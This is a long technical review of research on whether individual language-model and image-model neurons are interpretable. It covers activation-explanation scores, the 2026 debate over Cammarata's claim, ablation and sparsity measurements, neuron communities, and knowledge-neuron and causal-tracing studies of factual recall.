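Only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, scored above 0.7, a level at which the guesses account for about half of the variation. That count is based on a mix of random passages and passages that strongly activated the neuron. On random passages alone, only 732 neurons scored above 0.7.

A low score can mean that the neuron has no simple meaning, or that GPT-4 wrote a poor description or guessed badly from a good one. A side experiment on one layer of the smaller GPT-2 held these factors more or less constant. As in the rotation test, neurons scored higher than random directions, averaging about 0.15 compared with 0.06. When the team repeatedly adjusted directions to make them easier to describe, their average score rose to about 0.72.

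At Anthropic, Bricken and colleagues had a human rater score neurons and learned features without knowing which was which. The rater gave each unit up to 14 points, based on confidence in an explanation, how well it fitted the activations and the unit's effect on the next token, and how specific it was. The rater looked at weak activations as well as strong ones, which is a harder test than looking only at the passages that activate a unit most. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form a hypothesis, while the median learned feature scored 12. But the model had only one layer and 512 neurons, so each neuron may have had to represent more concepts than a neuron in a large model.

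Shone and Dunlap list most of these results among the reasons researchers moved from neurons to learned features. The view that each neuron contributes to several features, and that its contribution depends on context, was still common in August 2026, when Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) started from it in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*.

### The 2026 reversal

In October 2026, Cammarata, by then at the AI company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had drawn the wrong conclusion from its best-known examples. He called the essay a working hypothesis. It covers the old image model, the two famous cases from *Zoom In* and a new audit of language models.

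Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that others had developed to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100% of last-layer neurons then became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In small versions, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while large versions had separate neurons for specific kinds. When he retrained the original architecture, the deep layers were still messy, but the responses of even the least interpretable neurons he followed during training seemed to have spread from one subject to neighbouring ones.

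The new interpretation of the cat-and-car neuron relies on better tools. The old method generated an artificial image that activated the neuron as strongly as possible. According to 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, Cammarata's team kept this optimisation close to the activations that real images produce, and also examined what lowers the neuron's value. V shapes appeared to raise it, including the pointed faces of foxes, flames, the noses of cars and the jets of water from a fireboat. Round faces, balls and wheels lowered it. On this reading, the whiskers and fur in the old images came from the optimisation, which drifted towards animals because the training data contain so many of them.

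The supposed dog neurons in the car circuit have a similar explanation. 高 describes experiments in which software agents traced signals through the circuit and cut connections. These showed that the neurons respond to symmetrical objects facing the camera, whether dogs or cars. Cammarata adds that no later neuron reads the combination that was supposed to hide the car. This is a stronger objection than the new description of what the neurons respond to, because superposition is only useful to a network if later layers can separate the overlapping concepts. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

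The language model audit covers Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. It treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling each side a pole. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3. Tigges and colleagues gave the technical results in a companion paper in November.

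The 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things, so the rise from one to the other does not show how much neurons have changed. The first is the share of neurons whose activations GPT-4 could predict fairly accurately from a short description, and the second is the share of poles that seem to have one main job. A neuron with one job that is hard to put into words would fail the first test and pass the second. Counting poles also makes a difference. If a neuron's positive activations concern Colorado and its negative ones concern knitting, the neuron responds to two unrelated things, but each pole has a single job. Separating the poles is reasonable because the two signs add opposite vectors to the residual stream, but the earlier studies did not count this way.

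### Recursive generalization and superposition

Cammarata attributes a neuron's mix of responses to recursive generalization, in which the neuron first learns one thing and then grows offshoots, which grow offshoots of their own. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic. 高 gives an example from vision that runs from yellow rapeseed flowers to other yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli.

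Superposition, as Cammarata understands it, groups concepts because they rarely interfere with one another. Many groupings would work almost equally well, so the one that a network happens to learn is nearly arbitrary. The two accounts lead to different expectations:

| Observation | Superposition | Recursive generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Things that share a neuron | Often unrelated, and rarely present together | Connected by a chain of resemblances |
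| Order of learning | A new response can be unrelated to older ones | Each new response is close to an earlier one |
| A layer with fewer neurons | More unrelated concepts share each neuron | Each neuron covers a broader concept |
| A second training run | Different, equally arbitrary groupings | Groupings may differ, but resemblance still explains them |
| Later layers | Combine several neurons to separate the concepts | Can use the neuron's broad concept as it stands |

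Cammarata tried the third test directly. He reports that he cut layer 3b of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the model from scratch. The layer has no bypass, so the later layers receive only what passes through those 10 neurons. All 10 were readable. One responded to curves and rings, and replaced about ten detectors for curves at different angles.

This result is evidence against the idea that any shortage of neurons produces arbitrary mixtures, but it is a weak test of superposition because layer 3b detects curves and other simple shapes, which occur in most images. Common concepts did not go into superposition in the toy models described above either. Reducing the number of neurons in a layer that represents rare concepts would be more informative. The small versions of the whole network come closer to that test, because each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, the usual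 training set, accounts for only about one image in 1,000.

The chains of resemblance also need a control, because a creative observer can connect almost any two things in four steps. The route from rapeseed to broccoli, for example, is not obvious. One could mix real pairs of responses with random pairs drawn from different neurons, then ask raters to connect each pair without knowing which are real. If raters connected the random pairs almost as easily, the chains would be poor evidence. The order of learning would be stronger evidence. If "diy" appears in training after "iy" and before "do it yourself", and other neurons also gain responses step by step, then the chain describes something that happened in the network.

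The two accounts can also both be true. Superposition in the general sense does not require the concepts that share a neuron to be unrelated, and the toy models with correlated concepts placed related meanings close together. A network could have one broad neuron for cars, another for red things and a third for old things, and use combinations of the three to distinguish far more than three kinds of object. Every neuron would be readable, but a researcher who examined them one at a time would miss most of the concepts. Cammarata's evidence is much stronger against arbitrary grouping than against this kind of distributed code.

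### Replies to the essay

The first reactions to the essay ranged from enthusiasm to dismissal. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises several from an article in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the sparse probing study, found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive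 paid particular attention to the work during talks about acquiring or working with Goodfire.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because they measure different things. Good labels for individual neurons don't show which pairs of neurons jointly affect the output, and a model with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs that could. Labels would still be much better than having no meaningful parts to start from.

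Linda Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accepts part of the conclusion on theoretical grounds, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream of a well-trained model but not in its MLP neurons. If superposition occurred everywhere, the interference would cause too much noise, and the drawbacks of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefits. The residual stream also needs compression more, since it has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. Linsefors also points out that a method for splitting MLP weights into parts found fewer active parts than there were neurons. This argument would explain why neurons could be readable even though residual directions overlap, but it is a prediction about trained models and not a measurement of one.

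In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) returns to the problem that Bolukbasi's team found and asks which texts Goodfire's results rest on, because interpretability is meant to predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. The post proposes several harder kinds of text, including gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and puzzles whose rules the model must learn from the prompt. A neuron that responds to Colorado in ordinary text may respond to something else in gibberish, which an audit of ordinary text would not reveal. The post also suggests that an explanation should, at a minimum, predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

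In mixture-of-experts models, a component called the router chooses which blocks of neurons, called experts, run on each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a study of 23 models, found that neurons in experts look unusually selective only on the tokens the router sends them. In two models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from the sorting. This does not affect Qwen3-32B, which has no router. inneratom-ai has announced a separate labelling study to test the 90% figure, which so far rests on Goodfire's own audits.

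### Human studies of image models

Experiments from psychology can test researchers' interpretations of neurons. In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel (2023) showed participants images that strongly or weakly activated a unit, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. Across nine models, the newer and larger ones were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and some were harder.

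This result is hard to reconcile with Cammarata's claim that newer architectures made neurons more readable. Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement. The participants were not specialists and saw only a few examples, while Cammarata's team had improved images, both poles and unlimited time. The study also sampled units from many layers, whereas Cammarata's most dramatic improvement was in the last layer. But the participants had to predict responses to new images, which is a stricter test than agreeing that a label looks right.

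In *Local vs Distributed Representations*, first released in 2024, Julien Colin and colleagues compared neurons with learned directions. Across three experiments with a total of 560 participants, people found the directions easier to interpret than the neurons, and the difference was larger in the deepest layers. The directions also contributed more to the model's decisions. A human study by Dey and colleagues (2025) also favoured a basis other than the neurons.

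Together with the rotation test, these studies suggest that in the image models tested so far, random directions are hardest to read, neurons are easier, and directions chosen for the purpose are easier still. The scores from GPT-2 fall in the same order. Finding readable neurons, even a great many, therefore does not settle whether neurons are the best unit, although these results do not show that neurons in current language models are unreadable.

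### What counts as one thing, and what the model uses

Cammarata's percentages depend on where one draws the line for weak activations, as he acknowledges. One neuron in the audit fires strongly on the Titanic and weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. Suppose that such a neuron fires on 1,000 tokens in a sample, with these invented values:

| Subject | Tokens | Activation on each | Share of firings | Share of total activation |
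|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 100 | 10 | 10% | 40% |
| Other voyages | 300 | 3 | 30% | 36% |
| Steam engines | 600 | 1 | 60% | 24% |

Researchers could report one, two or three jobs for the same neuron, depending on which activations they examine, and all would have read them correctly. The strongest 10% of its firings are only for the Titanic, those above a fifth of the maximum also include other voyages, and a random sample is mostly steam engines. This is why Cammarata distrusts any single score for how clean neurons are. When he looked more closely at strong activations in some sets of neurons, about 97% of the neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were small.

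The number of things a neuron seems to respond to depends on the wording of the description as much as on the threshold. The same neuron could be described as responding to two things, cat faces and car fronts, or to one, V shapes. A broader description will always cover more of a neuron's responses, so coverage alone is no reason to prefer it. The description also has to exclude inputs that don't activate the neuron. If the V-shape account is right, a plain drawing of a V should activate the neuron, and a round-faced cat should not, even though it has whiskers and fur.

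The audit also shows that what activates a neuron can differ from what the neuron does. Some apparently unrelated responses of the Titanic neuron came just before the word "boat". The tool had looked only at the preceding text, so it missed that the neuron was helping to predict the next word. Shone and Dunlap therefore examined what neurons add to the residual stream. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Neurons can still fire on many unrelated inputs, because a neuron can make the same contribution in different contexts, as the one that adds "John" does, or different contributions at different times.

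The size of an activation also doesn't show how much the model depends on it. The weak response to steam engines might be noise that later layers ignore, or one of thousands of small contributions that together make up much of the layer's output. The recorded activations would be the same in both cases.

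## How few neurons a prediction needs: evidence from switching them off

Researchers can test whether a neuron's weak response matters by switching the neuron off and checking whether the model's predictions change. This method, called ablation, can test whether a group of neurons is necessary or sufficient for a prediction. The group is necessary if removing it changes the prediction, and sufficient if the prediction stays the same when everything else is removed. In practice, researchers remove only the other MLP neurons, often in just a few layers, and leave the attention layers and the rest of the network running.

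Researchers usually measure the damage in one of two ways. Loss is the average of $-\ln p$ over a text, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. KL divergence compares the predictions before and after the ablation, whichever token was right:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_t p(t) \ln \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the original probability of token $t$ and $q(t)$ is its probability after the ablation. The divergence is zero if the probabilities don't change. If the model was certain of a token, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69, when the ablation halves that token's probability, and about 4.6 when the ablation reduces it to 1%.

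A group can be necessary even when none of its members is. Suppose three neurons each add 4 to the score of the right token, which would otherwise be 0, and the only rival token has a score of 4:

| Neurons left | Score of the right token | Lead over the rival | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 8 | 99.97% |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 98.2% |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 1.8% |

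Any two of the three neurons are enough for the prediction, so a researcher who removed one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, even though removing all three makes the prediction fail. To detect this kind of redundancy, researchers have to remove neurons in groups. A model with a million neurons has about 170 quadrillion possible groups of three, so they need some rule for choosing which ones to test.

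### Removing the weakest activations

The simplest way to choose which neurons to keep is to rank them by how strongly they fire. Tigges and colleagues did this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. Loss rose by only 2.9%.

If the original loss was 2, for example, a 2.9% increase means that the probability of the correct token typically falls by about 6%, such as from 50% to 47%. This average effect is small, but it can hide serious damage to a few tokens or abilities, and it depends on the texts used in the test. The unusual inputs that testingthewaters proposed would be useful here too.

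In gated neurons, ranking by strength is also biased against activations with a negative gate product. The Swish function never goes below about −0.28, so these activations are weak unless the neuron's other product is large. The rule will therefore discard many activations in which both products are negative, even though these can matter. In the OLMo neuron that Gerstner and Schütze examined, they raised the probability of "again" where the word fitted. Tigges and colleagues describe using such activations to restore the model's reasoning after the weakest activations had been removed.

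*Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) gives another reason for caution. Some neurons give very different outputs for very similar inputs. Setting only the negative input sums of a few such neurons to zero damaged the model's grammar, while the same change to randomly chosen neurons did not. Weak activations as a group may have little effect on average loss even though some of them are essential.

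### Grouping a neuron's firings into modes

Tigges and colleagues found that a neuron has most of its influence on later layers when its activation is in the top 3% or bottom 3% of its range. For each of these extreme activations, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output, and called the result a subcircuit. They then grouped similar subcircuits into "modes". Two passages that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the neuron's subcircuits in them are similar.

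Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for the vast majority of the neuron's causal effect. The rest had a few modes that the researchers could describe. One neuron, for example, mainly concerns Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Weighting the modes by their effect partly solves the problem with the Titanic neuron, whose number of functions depended on which activations one examined. If its weak response to steam engines had no effect on later layers, that response would hardly count, however often it occurred. But the number of modes still depends on how similar two subcircuits must be to be clustered together. A strict rule could split "Colorado" into separate modes for cities, sports teams and ski resorts.

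The clustering could also produce a few distinct modes from almost anything, so the study includes random directions as baselines. As in the image studies described above, neurons doing better than random directions would not show that they are better than directions chosen for the purpose.

### Testing the written descriptions

Software agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. Tigges and colleagues then gave the description to a separate judge model. The judge was 95% accurate at telling passages that make the neuron fire from random text.

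This is a fairly easy test, because random text rarely resembles what activates the neuron. A judge given the description "Colorado" would do well even if the neuron fired on any mountainous American state, since few random passages mention Utah or Wyoming. Accuracy on a balanced test can also be misleading when the neuron rarely fires. Suppose it fires on one passage in 1,000 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron but would also flag 4,995 others, so only about 2% of the flagged passages would activate the neuron.

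The next test was more demanding because it measured how well the description could help restore the model's predictions. The researchers switched a neuron off, which raised the loss, and then replaced its strong activations with values that the judge had guessed from the description. This reversed 73% of the increase in loss that perfect guesses could have reversed. For example, if switching the neuron off raised the loss by 10 units, perfect guesses might lower it by only 8, because the simulation covers only strong activations. Recovering 73% of those 8 units would lower the loss by 5.8 units, or 58% of the original increase.

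The descriptions also made it possible to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Because the text is new, this is good evidence that a description captures something the neuron responds to, but it does not show that the description covers everything that activates it.

### The share falls and the number rises

All these results come from a single model, but inneratom-ai extended the ablation test to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. Of these, 17 were dense, meaning every neuron runs on every token, and six were mixtures of experts. The study measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

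In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, Google's open family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold over the same range, so the number that each token needed still went up:

| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
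| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The falling share supports the claim that large models are sparse relative to their size. But the absolute number of neurons matters more for understanding a whole prediction. Even if each of the 286,000 neurons had a perfect label, reading all the labels at one per second would take more than three days.

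inneratom-ai also found that the 7.8% of neurons kept in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B leaves something out. The model has a shared expert that runs on every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Counting its neurons among those kept raises the share to about 18%, which implies that the shared expert has roughly 500 neurons per layer. If all the active neurons compete in one ranking instead, the model needs about 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9%. That is still fewer than the largest Gemma model needs, but the gap is much smaller than the original figure suggests.

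The router may also partly explain why so few neurons are needed, because it excludes the neurons of every other expert before the ranking begins. inneratom-ai has not run the clustering check described above on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The check's result on two other models may not carry over, because the choice of expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B depends much less on which token is being processed. Even if it does, a neuron that runs only on certain tokens still has a narrow role in the working model, though part of that narrowness would come from the router.

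The count also depends on what replaces the missing activations. Thousands of weak contributions can add up to a large vector, and setting them all to zero removes it. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B and found that this changed its predictions a great deal. They then trained a matrix to adjust each layer's reduced output, which reversed much of the change in predictions. The adjusted layer output still differed considerably from the original, so much of what the weak neurons add seems to have little influence on predictions. However, the trained matrix may supply some of what the weak neurons contributed, so this is weaker evidence that the most active neurons are enough than a test that adds nothing to the network would give.

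Shabalin and Piotrowski also agree with Tigges and colleagues that strong firings are easier to interpret. On a test of whether a neuron's examples can be told apart from those of other neurons, neurons scored about as well as learned features when the examples came from their strongest firings. They did noticeably worse when the examples came from their whole range of activations, which formed several separate clusters.

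### Finding groups that work together

Keeping the strongest neurons shows how many a token needs under one rule, but not which of them work together or whether the same group does the same work elsewhere. Arora and colleagues had traced groups of neurons for chosen tasks. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for groups without choosing the tasks first. They ran Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, mostly educational web pages, Wikipedia articles and mathematical text, and proceeded in four steps:

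1. For each prompt, they scored every neuron's influence on the model's top prediction and kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers.
2. They connected pairs of neurons that appeared together much more often than their individual frequencies would predict.
3. A standard algorithm for finding clusters in networks divided the neurons into groups, or "communities". The researchers repeated this at six levels of detail and kept groups of up to 128 neurons.
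4. They tested the groups by ablation on about ten million new prompts.

The score in the first step is

$$\left| h \cdot \frac{\partial \ln p(\hat{y})}{\partial h} \right|$$

where $h$ is the neuron's activation and $\hat{y}$ is the model's top prediction. The derivative measures how quickly the log-probability changes as the activation changes, so the product estimates the effect of setting the activation to zero. As a check, Shilov and colleagues compared the 40 highest-scoring neurons in layer 18 with those that Sheridan Feucht and colleagues had linked to arithmetic by another method. The score recovered 17 of 28 neurons for addition and 14 of 15 for questions about weekdays.

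The ablation step consists of three tests on a chosen set of layers. Removing the group must change the prediction by a KL divergence of at least 0.7, which is about enough to lower a prediction's probability from 1 to one half. Keeping the group while removing the other neurons in those layers must change the prediction by at most 0.2. Removing both the group and the other neurons must again change it by at least 0.7. Without this third test, any group would look sufficient in layers that the prediction did not need.

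In the sufficiency test and the test of whole layers, the researchers leave running the few neurons that rank among the most important on more than 20% of prompts. A group that passes is therefore sufficient only when these "always on" neurons are also running.

### Six neurons for "an"

In English, the word after "an" must begin with a vowel sound. One group that Shilov and colleagues found consists of six neurons, one in each of six layers between layers 2 and 14, that promote such words. When the prompt was "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction was "essential", with a probability of 75%. When the six neurons were switched off, the top prediction became "crucial", with a probability of 33%.

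The researchers tested the group on 8,000 prompts that ended in "an", which they chose without checking whether the group had passed the tests on them:

| Change in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 |
| Remove every neuron except four "always on" neurons | 3.15 |
| Keep the six neurons and the four "always on" neurons | 0.053 |
| Remove six randomly chosen neurons | Close to 0 |

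Ten of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers were enough to preserve most of the predictions when the other layers ran normally. Removing the group of six neurons did more damage than removing almost all of them. Perhaps some of the other neurons counteract the group, so removing both partly cancels out. The group made no difference on some prompts, including common expressions such as "to give you an example", where the model can presumably predict the next word another way.

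To see how the six work together, Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts and tried all 64 combinations, with every other neuron in the six layers off except the "always on" ones:

| Members of the group that remain | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Those in layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
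| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, and it closely resembles the three-neuron example at the start of this section. The neuron in layer 14 has the largest effect by itself, yet the other five can replace it almost perfectly. The neurons' effects are not equal and don't simply add up. Keeping only the neurons in layers 5 and 12 preserves the predictions better than keeping the four that remain after removing those in layers 5 and 14.

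Other groups of neurons are much less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. We therefore cannot infer one group's redundancy from another's.

Redundancy helps explain why Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. It also limits the simulation test of written descriptions. If other neurons make up for the loss of one neuron, switching it off does almost no damage, so even a good description has almost nothing to repair. A fairer test for such neurons would simulate the whole group at once.

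### What it means to cover a prompt

Shilov and colleagues found that small groups of neurons covered 10.3% of the new prompts. A prompt counts as covered if at least one group passes all three tests in at least one layer. Such a group may account only for what one layer contributes at the last token of the prompt, which is much less than the whole prediction. The other layers, the attention layers and everything at earlier tokens run as usual.

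Coverage falls under stricter requirements, but some groups account for several layers at once. A single group accounted for at least four layers in 8.7% of prompts, and for at least 12 layers in 3.3%. Groups of at most 16 neurons covered 6.7% of prompts in at least one layer.

Some of these successes are due to chance, since the researchers tested thousands of groups on many combinations of layers. To estimate how many, they shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, keeping the group sizes and how often each neuron appeared the same. In a smaller run that used one million prompts for discovery, the real groups covered 9.94% of prompts and the shuffled groups covered 2.91%. The recurring combinations therefore matter, but a shuffled group may still pass if it contains one very influential neuron.

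In the same run, Shilov and colleagues also chose neurons by activation alone, and coverage was only 2.5 to 2.7%, slightly below that of the shuffled groups. A neuron can fire strongly without affecting the prediction, so the counts from the 23 models may include many neurons that a better rule would leave out.

Most of the groups do fairly local work. A language model sorted 5,281 of them by function and assigned 42% to common phrases, such as "each other", and almost 20% to suppressing a particular word. Grammar accounted for 3% of the groups but 15% of the prompts that the sorted groups covered. Retrieval and computation (including arithmetic, copying and recalling facts) accounted for about 4% of the groups and 3% of those prompts. The labels may be inaccurate, but they suggest that the method works best on frequent choices with a definite right answer.

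The other 90% of prompts may need hundreds or thousands of neurons. But the method could also have missed small groups. It covers only the last token, so it cannot find a group that reads one number at an earlier position and adds it to another at the end. It assigns each neuron to only one group at each level of detail, although a neuron may belong to several. Rare behaviours may occur too seldom in ten million prompts for the method to form a group for them.

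Some prompts could also fail because the model has more than one way to reach the answer. If other layers can replace everything that a set of layers contributes, removing that set changes little, and no group of neurons within it can pass the tests. The prediction would then count as uncovered even if each route used only a few neurons.

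## Where a fact is recalled: evidence from tracing

Shilov and colleagues found few small groups of neurons that recall facts, but their method relies on neurons that often occur together, and most individual facts are rare. Other researchers start from one fact and look for the parts of the model that produce it. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The answer isn't in the prompt, so it has to come from the weights. The two obvious positions to search are the end of the subject's name, where the model has just processed "Tower", and the end of the prompt, where it has to produce the answer. Only attention layers can carry information from one to the other.

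### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched at the position of the answer. They used BERT, which fills in blanks and can read the text on both sides, and gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank. They calculated an attribution score for each neuron:

$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

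Here $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal activation, and $P(w)$ is the probability of the right answer when the activation is $w$. In practice, the method raises the activation from zero to normal in 20 steps and adds up the estimated changes in probability. If only that neuron changes, the exact integral is $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, which is the probability lost by switching the neuron off. The score can therefore miss redundant neurons, such as those in the three-neuron example above, which would each score less than 0.02.

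For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top-scoring neuron. Some of these might respond to the prompt's wording rather than the fact, so they tried about nine wordings per fact and kept only the neurons that met this threshold for most of them. Across 27,738 facts, this left an average of 4.13 of BERT's 36,864 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers.

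The researchers adjusted how often a neuron had to recur until the average number of neurons per fact fell between two and five, so that figure is not evidence that a fact needs only four neurons. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts about different relations shared 0.09. Some of the neurons for Dublin therefore seem to be about capitals in general, so they cannot by themselves determine which city the model names.

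Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When the researchers chose neurons by activation instead of attribution score, setting them to zero lowered the probability by only 1.5%. The attribution score finds neurons that affect the answer, but a 29% drop would take a probability of 60% to 43%, which will often leave the right answer as the most likely one.

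Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by editing the neurons' output vectors, subtracting the old answer's vector and adding eight times the new answer's. The new answer became the top prediction for 34.4% of facts, compared with none when they edited random neurons. But a random neuron is usually almost inactive on a given prompt, so changing its output vector would make little difference. Neurons equally active on the prompt would have been a stricter control.

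*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends the search to models that process images as well as text. One of the methods it compares did the least damage to other knowledge, but its neurons also had less influence on the target fact, which shows why researchers need to measure both effects.

### Knowledge or patterns of words

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search in BERT for a rule of grammar. In "Carl cures those horses", the word before "horses" has to be plural. The search found one neuron for plural words and one for singular words. The plural neuron appeared for every word pair with "these" or "those", and the singular neuron appeared for 93% of pairs with "this" and 75% with "that".

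Switching off the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "both" and "several", which were not part of the search. But it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is more common with plural nouns but can go with a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues concluded that the neurons reflect which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule. Changing the neurons reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between a correct and an incorrect form. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite success rates between 1.66% and 47.86%, depending on the model and dataset.

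They argue that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", which don't count as knowledge because they don't carry over to other wordings of the same thing. They used ROME, an editing method that changes one MLP layer, to make GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache. When the prompt mentioned "tooth pain" instead, the edited model still recommended a dentist.

Some of these findings are stronger evidence against knowledge neurons than others. Finding grammar in the same layers with the same method is no objection, because an MLP layer could store both grammar and facts. Success rates could also be low because other neurons compensate for the few that researchers change. The toothache example is a stronger objection, though the model may have separate entries for "toothache" and "tooth pain", and the edit may have changed only one of them. Whether such a fragmented store counts as knowledge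 depends partly on how knowledge is defined.

Dai and colleagues blanked out "Dublin" in two sentences and measured the average activation of the neurons for Ireland's capital. The average was 5.77 on "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" and 1.27 on "Dublin just might be the most iconic destination in all of Ireland". This suggests that the neurons respond to more than the missing word, but the word "capital" alone might explain the difference.

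### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched every position in the prompt. Their method, causal tracing, damages the prompt and then repairs the network's internal states one at a time. It uses three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers record all its internal states.
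2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, so the model loses much of the information about which subject it is.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but return one state to its clean value. The later layers then continue from there.

The indirect effect of a state is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Meng and colleagues measured it on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. The average probability of the right answer was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run, so repairing all the damage would add about 18.6 percentage points. Partial repairs had these average effects at their peaks (layer numbers start at 0):

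| What the researchers restored | Position | Where the effect peaked | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The residual stream after one layer | Last token of the subject | Layer 15 | 8.7 |
| The outputs of ten MLP layers | Last token of the subject | Around layer 17 | 6.6 |
| The outputs of ten attention layers | Last token of the subject | – | 1.6 |
| The outputs of ten attention layers | Last token of the prompt | Around layer 32 | 8.0 |

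The effect in the middle layers at the end of the subject's name was surprising, whereas a strong effect at the end of the prompt is expected because the model makes its prediction there.

To check whether MLP layers were responsible, the researchers repeated the test with the MLP outputs at that token frozen at their corrupted values. Restoring the residual stream in the lowest layers then had almost no effect, while restoring it in higher layers worked nearly as well as before. Freezing the attention layers did not have this effect. The clean state from a low layer therefore seems to help only after middle MLP layers have processed it.

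Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers detect the subject and add its learned properties to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

### What the middle-layer peak shows

The peak shows that the outputs of these layers carry information that helps the model recover the answer, but that information may not be the answer itself. The middle layers might combine "Space" and "Needle" into a representation of the landmark, which a later layer uses to retrieve "Seattle". Restoring the middle layers' outputs would help in either case, and the frozen-output test would give the same result, because both accounts require the middle MLP layers to process the subject.

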